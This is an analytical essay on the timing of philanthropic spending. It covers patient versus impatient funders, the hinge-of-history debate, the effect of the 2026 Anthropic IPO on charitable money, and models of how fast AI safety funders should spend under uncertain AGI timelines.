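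The patient funder can also pay others to wait. Trammell's 2020 paper found that a patient funder often does best by investing until it can afford to subsidise later spending by less patient funders. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Trammell suggested promising to match whatever others spend on a cause in 20 years' time. *Some takes on patient philanthropy* proposes a trade that needs less money. A donor who wants to save instead gives for some years to causes that a less patient donor chooses, and afterwards the less patient donor saves or gives as the patient donor prefers. Like a bet on when TAI will arrive, this trade has the weakness that the patient donor has to trust someone to pay many years later.

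### Why small funders gain most from patience

Suppose the patient funder has only $100,000 and the large funder has $10 million. If the patient funder also spends 5% a year, it adds 1% to every year's budget. If it waits, the changeover comes after 138 years, when the large fund is empty and the small one has grown to $100 million. From then on, the small fund pays for all the work, and spending rises by 4.5% a year.

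By the patient funder's own values, waiting does about 450 times as much good as spending at the large funder's rate, or about ten times as much if their budgets are equal. Trammell proved that this relative gain grows without limit as the patient funder's share of the money falls towards zero. A very small patient funder would give up nearly its whole budget to avoid following the large funder's schedule.

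A law requiring a minimum payout would impose roughly that schedule. If the patient fund had to spend 5% a year, it would stay at $10 million forever and spend as if its discount rate were 5%. By the patient funder's values, it would do only a tenth as much good. The impatient funder would be better off, because total spending would rise immediately from $550,000 to $1 million a year. So the argument against payout rules depends on accepting the patient funder's view of how much later spending is worth.

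These ratios also assume that the cause will need money for centuries. If TAI will make both funds useless, each funder adds the yearly chance that TAI arrives to its discount rate. The table shows the results for several median arrival dates, with the other assumptions unchanged. The gain is the good the patient funder does by waiting, divided by the good it would do by matching the impatient funder's spending rate.

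| Median arrival | Wait, equal funds | Gain | Wait, patient fund 1% as large | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No TAI | 48 years | 10 times | 138 years | 450 times |
| 40 years | 21 years | 2.2 times | 85 years | 31 times |
| 20 years | 13 years | 1.5 times | 63 years | 10 times |
| 5 years | 4 years | 1.1 times | 26 years | 1.5 times |

Waiting is still better in every row, but the expected gain comes from a few unlikely outcomes. With a median of 20 years, there is an 89% chance that TAI arrives before the small fund spends anything. With a median of five years, the chance is 97%, and quite small changes to the assumptions would make waiting worse than spending.

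A small saver may also have less effect on the timing than the table implies. In 2020 Trammell thought that Open Philanthropy would probably offset most savings by the interview's listeners, spending roughly a dollar more for each dollar they saved. *Some takes on patient philanthropy* adds that a large funder with money left will pay for an excellent opportunity anyway, so the small saver makes a difference only if the opportunity appears after that money has run out.

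### When much more money is on the way

Both budgets in Trammell's model are fixed at the start, and no new funders appear. In the interview, he did consider what would happen if there were a two-thirds chance that new donors would bring in enough money to make a long-term fund worthless. The fund's expected value would fall to a third. Trammell thought this was unlikely to change the conclusion because the gains from waiting could be much larger. That is reasonable for a fund that grows for a century, but over 20 years at 5% a year, losing two-thirds of the expected value would cancel all the growth.

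In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project to detect new pathogens, argued in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that an influx of donations from Anthropic staff was a reason to give immediately. He wrote that many of them are sympathetic to effective altruism and might soon be able to sell valuable shares. Kaufman normally gives away half his income and was considering drawing on savings to give more.

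His example is a charity that will receive $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now, or half now and half next year. The second $100,000 would raise this year's funding by 9%, from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, but would raise next year's by only 1%. At η = 1, that money would do about nine times as much good this year as next. Even at η = 0.5, it would do about three times as much, and an ordinary investment would not triple in a year to make up the difference.

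Kaufman had another reason to give early that the percentages don't account for. Charities take time to hire staff and expand their programmes, so $10 million next year will achieve more if someone has already paid for the preparation. He regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) became its funder. He also recognised that Anthropic might fail, its shares might take years to reach the market, or its staff might want to support other causes.

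### The Anthropic money in late 2026

Anthropic went public in November 2026, sooner than Kaufman had assumed, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. He had cited a possible valuation of $300 billion and a prediction market whose median date for the public offering was June 2027. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, traced the resulting promises to charity, using share prices from 18 to 23 November.

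| Source | Approximate value | When the money could move | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable yet | The company has already transferred the shares |
| Staff pledges and company match | $70 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 | Staff have pledged shares; the company adds up to three for each one |
| Seven co-founders' pledges | $112 billion | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November | Not legally binding |

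Very little of this had reached charities. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that many employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the money may then sit in donor-advised funds, which must eventually give their assets to charity but have no yearly payout requirement. The sums also change with the share price. Those in the first two rows fell by a combined $12 billion in the four days to 23 November.

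Even slow spending would be large by the standards of the causes Kaufman supports. If the fund and the staff gave away 5% a year, they would give about $7 billion a year. Coefficient Giving has directed just over $8 billion in total since 2014. More may come from OpenAI, whose controlling foundation owns a stake worth about $130 billion, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026).

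Kaufman was right about the size and direction of the change, and the period when early gifts are unusually valuable has lasted longer than the one year in his example. But other funders have noticed this too. In July, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money to be available for such work later, and its chief executive said it wanted to spend faster. The advantage of giving early shrinks as more donors do it.

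Some charities are already using the interval to prepare. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by mobile phone, raised investment this year to secure a much larger supply of phones. Without that supply, it could not enrol new recipients fast enough to use a sudden increase in donations.

### Who else will pay, and when

Trammell and Kaufman reach opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about other people's spending. A lone donor can satisfy the rule r = δ + ηg by choosing g, the yearly growth in spending on the cause, but a small donor can't choose g because it depends on what other people spend. For a small donor, giving now does more good than waiting a year if δ + ηg is greater than the return, r.

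With a 5% return, a 0.5% discount rate and η = 1, the donor should give now if total funding is growing by more than 4.5% a year. In Trammell's model, total funding does not grow until the impatient funder's money runs out, so the patient funder waits. In Kaufman's example, it grows tenfold in a year. If the median arrival date for TAI is 20 years away and TAI will make money useless, the discount rate rises to 4%, and funding growth of just over 1% a year is enough to favour giving now.

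A donor could instead save through the surge and spend after it. If funding rose tenfold and stayed there, the donor's money would have to grow for 51 years to do as much good as it would have done before the rise. With the 20-year median for TAI, it would have to grow for more than 200 years. Saving makes much more sense if the surge ends.

Whether it will end is unclear. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy whom Pollard interviewed, expects people newly rich from AI to give with unusual urgency, but says few technology executives have managed to give away their fortunes. If donors who expect TAI soon spend most of their money by the mid-2030s and TAI has still not arrived, the work may be short of funds in the 2040s. Anyone who had saved would then be in the position of Trammell's patient funder. If the fortunes mostly stay in company funds and donor-advised accounts, there will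 be plenty of money in the 2040s and private savings will add little.

The best time to spend also depends on the type of work being funded. In 2020 Trammell advised patient donors against spending on Covid-19, because most of the damage would occur within a few years and governments and less patient donors were willing to pay. AI safety research may attract less of the new money than donors expect. Olson reports that Anthropic intends to keep much of its safety research inside the company and use its new fund for other giving, possibly including help for workers affected by AI.

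The company has also ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, although in 2026 it gave $40 million from other money to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Donors who support political campaigns on AI therefore have less reason than global health donors to expect a tenfold increase in funding or to spend all their savings before spring 2027.

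## Whether the present is an unusually important time to act

Some years offer better chances to do good than others. Someone who wanted to shape American government could have done far more in 1787, when delegates in Philadelphia were writing the constitution, than a century later. Trammell's model of giving includes a scale factor for such differences. If that factor is much higher today than it will be later, a donor should spend now, even though the money would grow if invested.

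The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the present was unusually important, writing in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history." If people act wisely over the next few centuries, he argued, humanity will survive its most dangerous period and could spread through the galaxy. Many longtermists, who hold that an action's effects on the very long-run future matter most, agree. Some point to nuclear weapons and engineered viruses, which let people destroy themselves before they are wise enough not to. Others think the first superintelligent AI, or whoever controls it, could permanently set the values that govern the rest of history.

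William MacAskill, a philosopher then at Oxford and a founder of effective altruism, thinks Parfit was probably wrong. He made the case in an online post, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), and revised it for a book on Parfit's legacy. The revised version, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), concludes that altruists should generally invest their resources.

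### What "influential" means

MacAskill defines the influence of a time as the expected good someone can do by spending one unit of resources directly at that time, not counting what they could achieve by investing it.

How much one person can influence the future in a given period is different from how much happens in that period. The 20th century may have mattered more than the 17th, but the 17th had about a fifth as many people, so one person might have been able to do more. Influence also depends on knowledge. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed the whole human future, but had no way of knowing it, lived at a pivotal time but not an influential one.

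Unless the present is unusually influential, longtermists have a strong reason to save. Humanity may last for a billion years, so donors who wait two centuries could still affect almost all of that future, and their savings compound in the meantime. If those savings grow one percentage point a year faster than the world economy, their share of it rises sevenfold in 200 years.

### The argument from a low prior

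MacAskill first estimates, before looking at any evidence, how likely this century is to be the most influential of all. In 2019 he gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, which alone implies an expected future of a million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, this one has a one in a million chance. He raised this estimate to 1 in 100,000 because later centuries have less future left to influence.

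Strong enough evidence can overcome a low prior. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Raising a probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10,000. A well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual 5% significance level gives a factor of about 3.

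MacAskill guessed that people living at the hinge would certainly see signs of it, but that people in 1 of every 100 ordinary centuries would see equally convincing signs. For example, the Qin philosopher Li Si urged his ruler to unify China by conquest, calling it the "one moment in 10,000 ages". On these guesses, seeing such signs makes it about 100 times more likely that we live at the hinge, which raises the probability to only about 1 in 1,000. After allowing for general features of the present, such as its fast economic growth, MacAskill settled on a probability between 0.1% and 1%.

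He also thinks people who believe they live at the hinge of history should suspect their own reasoning, just as someone who deals a supposedly shuffled pack and finds every card in order should doubt that it was shuffled. Current events always seem important to the people living through them, and those who want more work on preventing extinction have a motive to exaggerate the danger.

### The argument from growing knowledge

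MacAskill also argues that influence has risen over time and will probably keep rising. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and had no idea how long humanity might last or what could threaten it, so MacAskill would rather that person had passed their money on to us. Even in 1970, nobody had worked out that a nuclear war could cause a "nuclear winter". People in 2100 will presumably find similar gaps in what we know.

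Carl Shulman, a researcher whom MacAskill credits with shaping his ideas, doubted this in a comment on the 2019 post. Alan Turing and other pioneers of computing discussed the dangers of AI from the start, and an altruist who began working on them in 1960 would have been almost the only person doing so. Founding a field does more good per person than making an existing one 1% larger. MacAskill conceded that he had probably been wrong to say that altruists a few decades ago would not have thought of these risks.

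Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, finds two further faults in the argument. First, it requires us to be more influential than everyone before us, which is itself unlikely if we set priors as MacAskill does. Second, it compares direct spending in 1600 with direct spending today, but a donor today must choose between spending and investing. If better knowledge has raised the value of spending and investing by the same amount, the trend favours neither.

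### Replies to the low prior

Ord objected that the prior should fall over time instead of staying level across all future centuries. Extinction and a permanent lock-in of values can each happen only once, so an early occurrence of either rules out a later one.

To illustrate, he used Laplace's rule of succession. If something has not happened in n periods and we know nothing else about how likely it is, the rule gives it a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next period. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is roughly 1 in 2,000. But Ord prefers to count lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so n is about 20 and the chance is about 5%. A variant he likes better gives 2.5%.

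The result depends mostly on the choice of prior. With a prior of 5%, evidence as weak as that single medical trial would raise the probability to 14%, and MacAskill's factor of 100 would raise it to 84%.

MacAskill answered that Ord was estimating the chance of a decisive event, not the chance that people today can do more about the future than anyone else. Ord also admitted that his rule fits the past badly, since it gave only a 1 in 2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without such an event. MacAskill's prior has the opposite problem of implying that extinction or lock-in in the next century is almost impossible, a strange conclusion to reach without looking at any actual dangers. Both men agree that earlier generations deserve more weight, but neither has a good way to say how much.

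Mogensen argues that MacAskill changed the claim he was testing. Parfit thought the present mattered because humanity's survival was in doubt. MacAskill instead asks whether we are among the most influential people in a civilisation that will one day settle other star systems. Anyone who knew that we were would also know that humanity will survive, and so would have no reason to work on preventing extinction.

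Allowing for that doubt changes the arithmetic, as William Kiely showed in another comment on the 2019 post. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of dying out this century and otherwise lasts exactly 1,000 centuries. The expected length is about 900 centuries, and 1/900 is 0.11%. But if this century is the last, it is certainly the most influential of those remaining. The correct prior is therefore

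10% × 1 + 90% × 1/1,000 = 10.09%.

The prior is the average of 1/N over the possible lengths N, not 1 divided by the average length. MacAskill accepted this correction, but replied that being the most influential century in a short future matters little, so longtermists should consider only the long futures. Kiely objected that a future may be short only because nobody acted in time. Their disagreement depends on whether people today can reduce the risk of extinction. If they can't, this could be the most influential century left, but that wouldn't give anyone a reason to spend now.

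### Why early or fast-changing times might matter more

Early people can affect everyone who comes after them. MacAskill thinks this makes little difference, because the first person ever to live has only twice as many people after them as the median person does. Shulman gave stronger reasons to think that early people have more influence. While the population is small, one person's resources are a larger share of the total. And if extinction or lock-in had a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, one or the other would almost certainly happen within a million years, leaving later people little to decide. MacAskill called these powerful considerations, but pointed out that living in a small population doesn't help people who have no idea what to do.

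Present growth rates cannot last either. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. While growth is fast, people invent new technologies quickly and are more likely to come across a decisive one. MacAskill considers this the best argument that the present is unusual. A high risk of extinction is also temporary, since no civilisation could survive one indefinitely.

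However, these arguments are about the importance of a period lasting centuries or even millennia, and a donor needs to know whether this decade is a better time to give than the next few. MacAskill adds that fast change makes long-term projects harder to plan.

### The most influential time and the best time to spend

Whether to spend today depends on how influence changes over the period in which a donor can realistically hold money. Whether today is the most influential time is a different question, because it also compares today with the past and with a future too distant for any fund to reach, and neither is relevant to the donor's decision.

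Suppose a dollar does I₀ units of good today and I₁ units after t years. A donor too small to affect the field does more good by waiting if

I₁ × e^((r − δ)t) > I₀,

where r is the return and δ the discount rate, as before. At 5% and 0.5%, spending now is better only if today is more than 2.5 times as influential as 20 years from now. For a 40-year wait it would have to be six times as influential, and for a century 90 times.

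The present could therefore be more influential than any later time and still be the wrong time to spend. If influence fell by 1% a year forever, a donor who waited 40 years would do four times as much good. Conversely, the most influential time might be 10,000 years away, but a donor who cannot get money to it should ignore it.

MacAskill also considers the narrower claim that we are among the most influential people of the next 1,000 years. He thinks this is unlikely too, but *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* criticises him for not giving it a probability. This omission is serious because the narrower claim is much more relevant to the donor's decision.

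The result also depends heavily on how likely the fund is to lose its money or its purpose. In 2019 MacAskill thought a small fund could earn at least 2% a year and would lose less than that, so waiting would be better even if influence stayed the same. Other commenters doubted that institutions keep their aims that well. At a 5% yearly chance of loss, the whole advantage in the example disappears.

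### Patient and urgent longtermists

The debate produced two informal schools. Urgent longtermists expect critical events in the next few decades, while patient longtermists think the best opportunities will probably come later. The EA Forum's *Patient altruism* defines the patient view as the belief that people can do more good by investing their resources and using them later. Those resources include time and skills as well as money.

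Owen Cotton-Barratt, who helped to run a programme for new researchers, argued in December 2020 that it is a mistake to equate patient longtermism with saving and urgent longtermism with spending. Most longtermist donations pay for research, training, books and recruitment, which donors hope will bring in more people and money later. This spending is therefore an investment for the movement, even though the donor no longer has the money. Cotton-Barratt judged that longtermism's resources had grown far faster than the stock market over the previous 20 years.

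On this view, a patient donor might give immediately to voting reform or better education, which could take 60 years to produce benefits, while an urgent donor might keep cash ready for a crisis. Cotton-Barratt leaned towards giving now in both cases, but was slightly more sympathetic to saving in the urgent one.

Such rapid growth must end eventually, so giving earlier may only make the same growth happen sooner. Earlier giving still does lasting good if the people it recruits go on to build up resources for the same cause. A cash gift to a poor family may also earn a high return at first, for example by paying for an iron roof, but the money then passes to people who use it for their own purposes.

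MacAskill's case for investing includes recruiting altruists as well as buying shares. Mogensen doubts that anyone can consistently distinguish investment from direct spending. If recruiting altruists is investment, it is odd to treat persuading the public to abolish torture as direct spending. And if investment means anything done for a distant benefit, nearly everything longtermists fund is investment, so advising them to invest gives them no guidance.

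### Waiting in order to learn

Waiting can be worthwhile even if the money earns nothing. MacAskill imagines a donor who has a 60% chance of choosing well today, while a later donor would have an 80% chance. If a good choice is worth 1 and a bad one 0, passing the money on raises its expected value by a third, from 0.6 to 0.8. A fund growing at 4.5% a year would take more than six years to gain as much.

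Better options may also appear later. Suppose the best use of a grant today does one unit of good, and a later donor is equally likely to find one that does two units or one that does half a unit. The average is 1.25, so it is better to wait. If the chance of the better option is only 10%, the average is 0.65 and the donor should spend now.

How long to wait depends on what information is missing and who can find it. A donor who hasn't studied the options may need only a few months, or could follow the advice of someone who has. Other questions are unresolved for everyone. MacAskill's list includes how AI will develop, whether civilisation could recover from a collapse, and how to weigh a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Keeping money in an index fund doesn't help answer these questions, and if every donor waited for the research, nobody would fund it.

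Moral learning gives donors a reason to wait only if they trust the values of later generations. A Victorian who expected their descendants to reject Victorian morality might have preferred to act immediately. MacAskill thinks later generations are more likely to be right about morality.

Donors can learn some things only by funding programmes. MacAskill credits randomised trials, among other advances, with teaching donors how to help people in poor countries, and a trial needs a programme to test. In Forethought's podcast episode *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, he worries that giving well on a large scale may require a long series of real-world attempts, which AI could not shorten by thinking more. In that case, a donor who saved everything until 2045 could have a large fund and little idea how to use it. Regular small grants with careful follow-up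 would reduce that risk and use little of the fund.

MacAskill doesn't think learning justifies waiting forever. Discoveries become rarer, as they do in Irlam's model, and every generation that waits leaves less of the future to influence.

### If transformative AI is decades away

If the arrival of transformative AI (TAI) is the most important time to influence the long-term future, longtermists need money and knowledge in the years before it, and a fund designed to last for centuries would be poorly suited to that need. A later arrival would give savings more time to grow and researchers more time to learn, but the chance that TAI comes early reduces the advantage of waiting.

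Suppose money becomes useless once TAI arrives, and a small donor is considering waiting 20 years to give. If the median arrival date is 40 years away, the fund's expected value grows 1.7-fold over that time, so waiting is better unless a dollar has more than 1.7 times as much influence today as it would in 20 years if TAI had still not arrived. With a median of 20 years, the threshold is only 1.2. With a median of five years, the fund will probably be useless within 20 years, and a dollar's influence would have to rise more than sixfold to justify waiting. For the longer medians, a moderate change in what donors know, or in how many others are funding the work, could easily change which option is better.

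MacAskill has moved towards acting now. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said he took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He had been informally comparing forecasters since writing about the hinge, and found that people who studied how a particular process worked, such as the spread of Covid or the growth in computing power, had done better than people who expected broad historical trends to continue. He acknowledged that superforecasters mostly disagreed with him about AI. Their poor record since then supports his change of mind about capabilities.

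He also gave a specific reason to think the next five to ten years are special. Investment in AI is rising from a tiny share of the economy to a large one. This rise can happen only once, and progress should be unusually fast while it lasts.

MacAskill now works on "AGI preparedness". In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he discussed how to steer the world through the transition to superintelligence, and considered the character of AI systems the most underrated way to improve the outcome. He expects that people can leave many, but not all, other problems to more capable AI. That gives large donors a new reason to hold some money back, since they could later pay AI researchers to speed up work on neglected problems such as defences against engineered diseases. According to the Forethought episode, this case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

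Ord, who defended the higher prior in 2019, puts more weight on AGI arriving late. In his own interview with Wiblin, he called for a mix of work that would be useful whether AGI arrives next year or after 2040.

MacAskill's argument from investment also implies that the special period will end. AI's share of the economy cannot keep rising at this rate, and if the surge in investment ends without producing TAI, progress will probably slow and a late arrival will become more likely. Donors with money left would then have decades to use what they had learned from the surge.

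## Spending schedules when the arrival date is uncertain

The spending rule for a lone donor assumes that the chance of arrival is the same every year, and that the good done by each year's spending doesn't depend on spending in other years. Neither assumption fits AI safety well. In most forecasts the yearly chance of AGI rises and then falls, and research from 2027 may still help if AGI arrives in 2045. Two models for AI safety funders allow for both. In one, the funder never spends more than about 5% of its money a year. In the other, the best rate is at least 5% and can reach 35%. Much of the difference comes from different assumptions about whether money will still be worth having after AGI.

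### Paying for enough research in time

Michael Dickens, who also applied Ramsey's rule to philanthropy, wanted to check the intuition that donors should spend faster if AGI is near. His *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* models a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety research. Once a decade, the funder chooses how much to spend on research and invests the rest.

Making AGI safe takes a certain amount of research, and nobody knows how much. If the funder has paid for enough by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and the funder can spend any remaining money on other good things. Otherwise everyone dies. The best schedule has the highest total, over all decades, of

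(chance that AGI arrives in that decade) × (chance that the research so far is enough) × log(money left).

Spending early improves the second factor if AGI comes soon. Saving leaves more money at the end and, thanks to investment returns, can pay for more research in total. The arrival date and the amount of research needed both follow lognormal distributions, so either could be several times the median.

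If the median arrival date is ten years away, the funder should spend 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% a year after that. If the median is about 2050, spending peaks at 3% a year. If the median is a century away, the funder should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. In each case the rate falls once the median date has passed, because every decade without AGI makes a very late arrival more likely.

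Dickens gets these yearly figures by dividing each decade's spending by ten, so "5% a year" means half the fund within a decade. Using ten-year steps makes the problem small enough for a computer to solve, with 20 decisions over two centuries instead of 200, but it also prevents the funder from reacting to a warning in the middle of a decade. The model also assumes that money turns into research instantly and at any scale. This makes waiting look better than it is, since a real field needs years to train researchers.

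When a reader asked about labour, Dickens tried the same model with people in place of money. He assumed that the field has 1% of the labour it will probably need, that recruiting and training return 20% a year, and that the median arrival date is 2050. Under these assumptions, everyone should recruit and train until 2050 and do no research before then. This advice is hard to accept because it leaves a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives before any safety research is done. Dickens was not sure that he had modelled labour correctly.

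### Money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, also imagine one funder with all the money, but they divide its spending in two. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI systems. Influence is the funder's control over how companies develop AGI, whether through personal contacts or through legislation. The funder starts with $4 billion and can change its spending continuously. With spending in millions of dollars and the values Cook thought most likely, the three stocks change each year as follows:

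change in money = growth − research spending − influence spending

change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

change in influence = (influence spending)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 × c − 25% of existing influence

The exponents on spending set how fast returns diminish. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research, and doubling influence spending produces 15% more influence. The research exponent of 0.3, which corresponds to η = 0.7 in the lone donor's rule, strongly favours steady funding. Spending $100 million a year for four years produces 2.6 times as much research as spending $400 million in one year, ignoring any research that goes out of date.

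People who already have influence gain more of it more easily, but it decays quickly because new companies enter the field and old contacts become less important. It halves every 2.8 years, so the influence a funder had in 2022 would be almost worthless by 2050. Cook and Corlouer put c, the amount of influence a dollar buys compared with 2015, at 0.6 in 2022 and expected it to fall eventually to 0.02 as more groups competed for the attention of AI developers.

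Research stays useful for much longer. They guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. Losing 3% a year would leave 43% after 28 years, which is above that range and makes sense only if much of the research does not depend on those models.

Money grows by 20% a year at first, and the rate falls to 8.5% over roughly a decade. The initial rate is higher than any ordinary investment reliably earns because it includes money from new donors, who had helped the effective altruism movement's wealth grow by about 21% a year since 2015.

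### From preparedness to a chance of success

Cook and Corlouer combine research (R) and influence (I) into one number, preparedness:

S = (0.6 × R^0.3 + 0.4 × I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

The formula gives a higher preparedness when research and influence are balanced, since a safety technique is of limited use if no AI developer adopts it. Ten units of each give a preparedness of 10, whereas 20 units of research and no influence give only 3.6.

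If AGI arrives when preparedness is S, the chance of success is

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−k(S − S₀))).

This is an S-shaped curve. Extra preparedness helps little at first, most when the chance of success is near 50%, and little again once success is almost certain. The user sets k and S₀ by choosing how steep the curve is and how likely success would be if AGI arrived immediately. Cook and Corlouer set that likelihood at 25%, 10% and 4% for their easy, medium and hard cases. With the steepness they chose, the funder needs about 5, 22 or 64 more units of preparedness, respectively, to reach a 50% chance of success.

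For each possible year, the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives that year by the chance of success then, and adds up the results. It discounts later years by 2% a year because some other catastrophe might come first, so success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as success in 2022. The model assigns no value to money left over when AGI arrives.

Users can add a "fire alarm", a period just before arrival when the funder knows AGI is coming and can spend much faster. Cook and Corlouer thought the alarm might last six months and the funder would spend only a tenth of its money in that time. They also expected that money to achieve little, because only a few people inside the leading company could do useful research by then. Even so, a six-month alarm raised the value of the best schedule by 36%, and a year-long alarm in which the funder spent a fifth of its money raised it by 56%. Unexpectedly,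 adding an alarm also made it better to spend faster beforehand.

### The schedules that came out

The main results assume no fire alarm. Each cell of the table gives the best average spending rate for 2022–2030, followed by how much better the whole schedule does than spending 4% a year forever.

| Difficulty of success | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year; 38% better | 18% a year; 18% better | 15% a year; 12% better |
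| Medium | 30% a year; 39% better | 12% a year; 15% better | 10% a year; 12% better |
| Hard | 35% a year; 12% better | 8% a year; 6% better | 5–6.5% a year; 2% better |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year on AI risk, and concluded that they should spend at least 5% and in some cases up to 35%. The best schedules were generally 5–15% better than spending only the interest. Interest here means all growth in the fund, so a funder spending only the interest would have started at 20% a year.

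The late-arrival cases, with a median of 2050 and a 25% chance that AGI arrives after 2075, still involve a lot of saving. If the growth rate falls smoothly, it averages about 14% over 2022–2030. A funder who spends 10% a year therefore ends the decade richer, while one who spends 30% because AGI may be close shrinks the fund.

Difficulty has opposite effects at the two ends of the table. When success is hard and AGI is decades away, the funder should save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, but a median only eight years away leaves no time for that. In a few cases, a funder who expects AGI by 2030 should still save for a late arrival, such as when the chance of success if AGI came immediately is 0.1%, the discount rate is low, and research can largely replace influence. Conversely, a funder with a median of 2050 should spend fast if influence is essential and its price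 is rising quickly.

How much money a funder has matters more than when they spend it. In Cook and Corlouer's tests, a funder with 50% more money had a 22% higher chance of success. Switching from spending 4% a year to the best schedule in the middle cell of the table gives a 15% higher chance, about the same as having a third more money.

These results depend on around 40 inputs, some of which Cook had considered for only five minutes. In a later test, Cook treated nearly all of them as uncertain. The best constant spending rate was then 4–6% a year, and the best plan with one change of rate was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These figures come from few simulations, but they are a better guide than any single cell in the table for a funder who doubts the inputs.

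The model's biggest weakness for late arrival is its assumption that nobody outside the funder's control does any research. Over several decades, universities and companies might do most of the research, and the funder's schedule would then hardly matter. In the model, the funder also can't use its influence to delay AGI. Cook and Corlouer thought this omission made little difference for early arrival but more for late arrival.

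### Why the two models disagree

In Dickens's model, money left over after AGI arrives has value equal to the logarithm of the amount, so the last dollars are extremely valuable. The funder never spends everything, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value, and the funder spent far more each decade, sometimes the entire fund. Cook and Corlouer also assumed that leftover money had no value.

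Dickens's newer model, in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), also drops the value of leftover money. It is for a single donor who wants to give equal amounts every year until AGI makes money worthless. If that will happen in five years, the donor should give 20% of the starting sum each year, and if it will happen in ten, 10%. A donor who thinks the two equally likely puts half the money into each plan, and so gives 15% a year for five years and 5% a year for the next five. With a full probability distribution over AGI dates and a median of seven years, the first year's gift is about 20%.

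Dickens's highest rate rose from 5% to 20%, mostly because he changed his mind about what money will be worth. But the new model leaves out investment returns, and it assumes rather than derives that equal yearly gifts are best.

The original models also differ in their assumptions about diminishing returns. The funder in Dickens's first model loses nothing by concentrating research in one decade, while the funder in Cook and Corlouer's model gets much less from a sudden rush and so has to start early. Cook and Corlouer also assume that the fund grows unusually fast, and assuming slower growth lowers its best spending rate.

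The three models give more similar spending rates when AGI is expected later. Moving the median arrival date in Dickens's newer model from seven years away to 28, with the spread scaled in proportion, lowers the first gift to about 5%. Cook and Corlouer's range for a median 28 years away is 5–15%, and Dickens's older model peaks at 3%. For a median seven to ten years away, the rates range from 5% to 35%. A rough estimate of what money will be worth after AGI is therefore enough only for a donor who expects it late.

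### Trammell's criticisms

Phil Trammell thought the 2022 model was largely on the right track for someone who controls the entire AI safety budget. But from a quick reading, he concluded that its mistakes were serious enough to make the numerical results unreliable. In particular, the value of spending after the fire alarm depended on the unit used to measure money.

Suppose the funder spends $400 million on research during a six-month alarm, a rate of $800 million a year. The exponent for research is 0.05 during the alarm and 0.3 before it. If spending is measured in millions, 800^0.05 is 1.4 and 800^0.3 is 7.4, so research proceeds about five times more slowly than it would have with the same spending before the alarm. If spending is measured in billions, 0.8^0.05 is 0.99 and 0.8^0.3 is 0.94, so changing only the unit makes spending slightly more productive during the alarm than before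 it.

Cook replied that the main results include no spending after an alarm and so avoid this error. The later test with uncertain inputs should avoid it too, because it uses the same returns before and after the alarm. But the gains of 36% and 56% from an alarm depend on the error. Cook planned to fix this by keeping the exponent the same and multiplying the returns during the alarm by a constant, but later wrote that he had never computed the corrected results.

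Dickens's older model has a similar weakness. It assigns zero to extinction and the logarithm of the remaining money to survival, so surviving with $1 billion scores 0 if money is measured in billions of dollars and 6.9 if it is measured in millions. The choice of unit therefore affects how much the funder should sacrifice to prevent extinction.

Trammell also questioned whether all funders could be modeled as one. A donor who controls only part of the money has to consider how others will respond, as in Trammell's own model of a patient and an impatient funder, and he thought this explained part of the difference between his conclusions and Cook's. He did not know whether the simplification was accurate enough for AI safety. Cook thought it was, because the funders shared the goal of avoiding catastrophe and their work seemed to have little effect on how much AI companies spent on safety.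 That was reasonable in 2022, when there were a few like-minded funders, but it is harder to defend now that thousands of newly rich employees may be about to give.

### What a better forecast is worth

A funder could also spend time or money on finding out when AGI will arrive. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, measured the value of this by comparing the best schedule under the funder's old belief with the best schedule under the new one. Cook scored both assuming the new belief is right.

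The comparison used a short timeline with a median of 2027 and a medium one with a median of 2039. According to the essay's summary, correcting a nearly certain but false belief in medium timelines raises the chance of success by 40%, and correcting a false belief in short timelines raises it by 20%. In the essay's discussion, the largest gains instead go to people who were wrongly sure of short timelines. In the main model's example, the gains are 20% and 35%.

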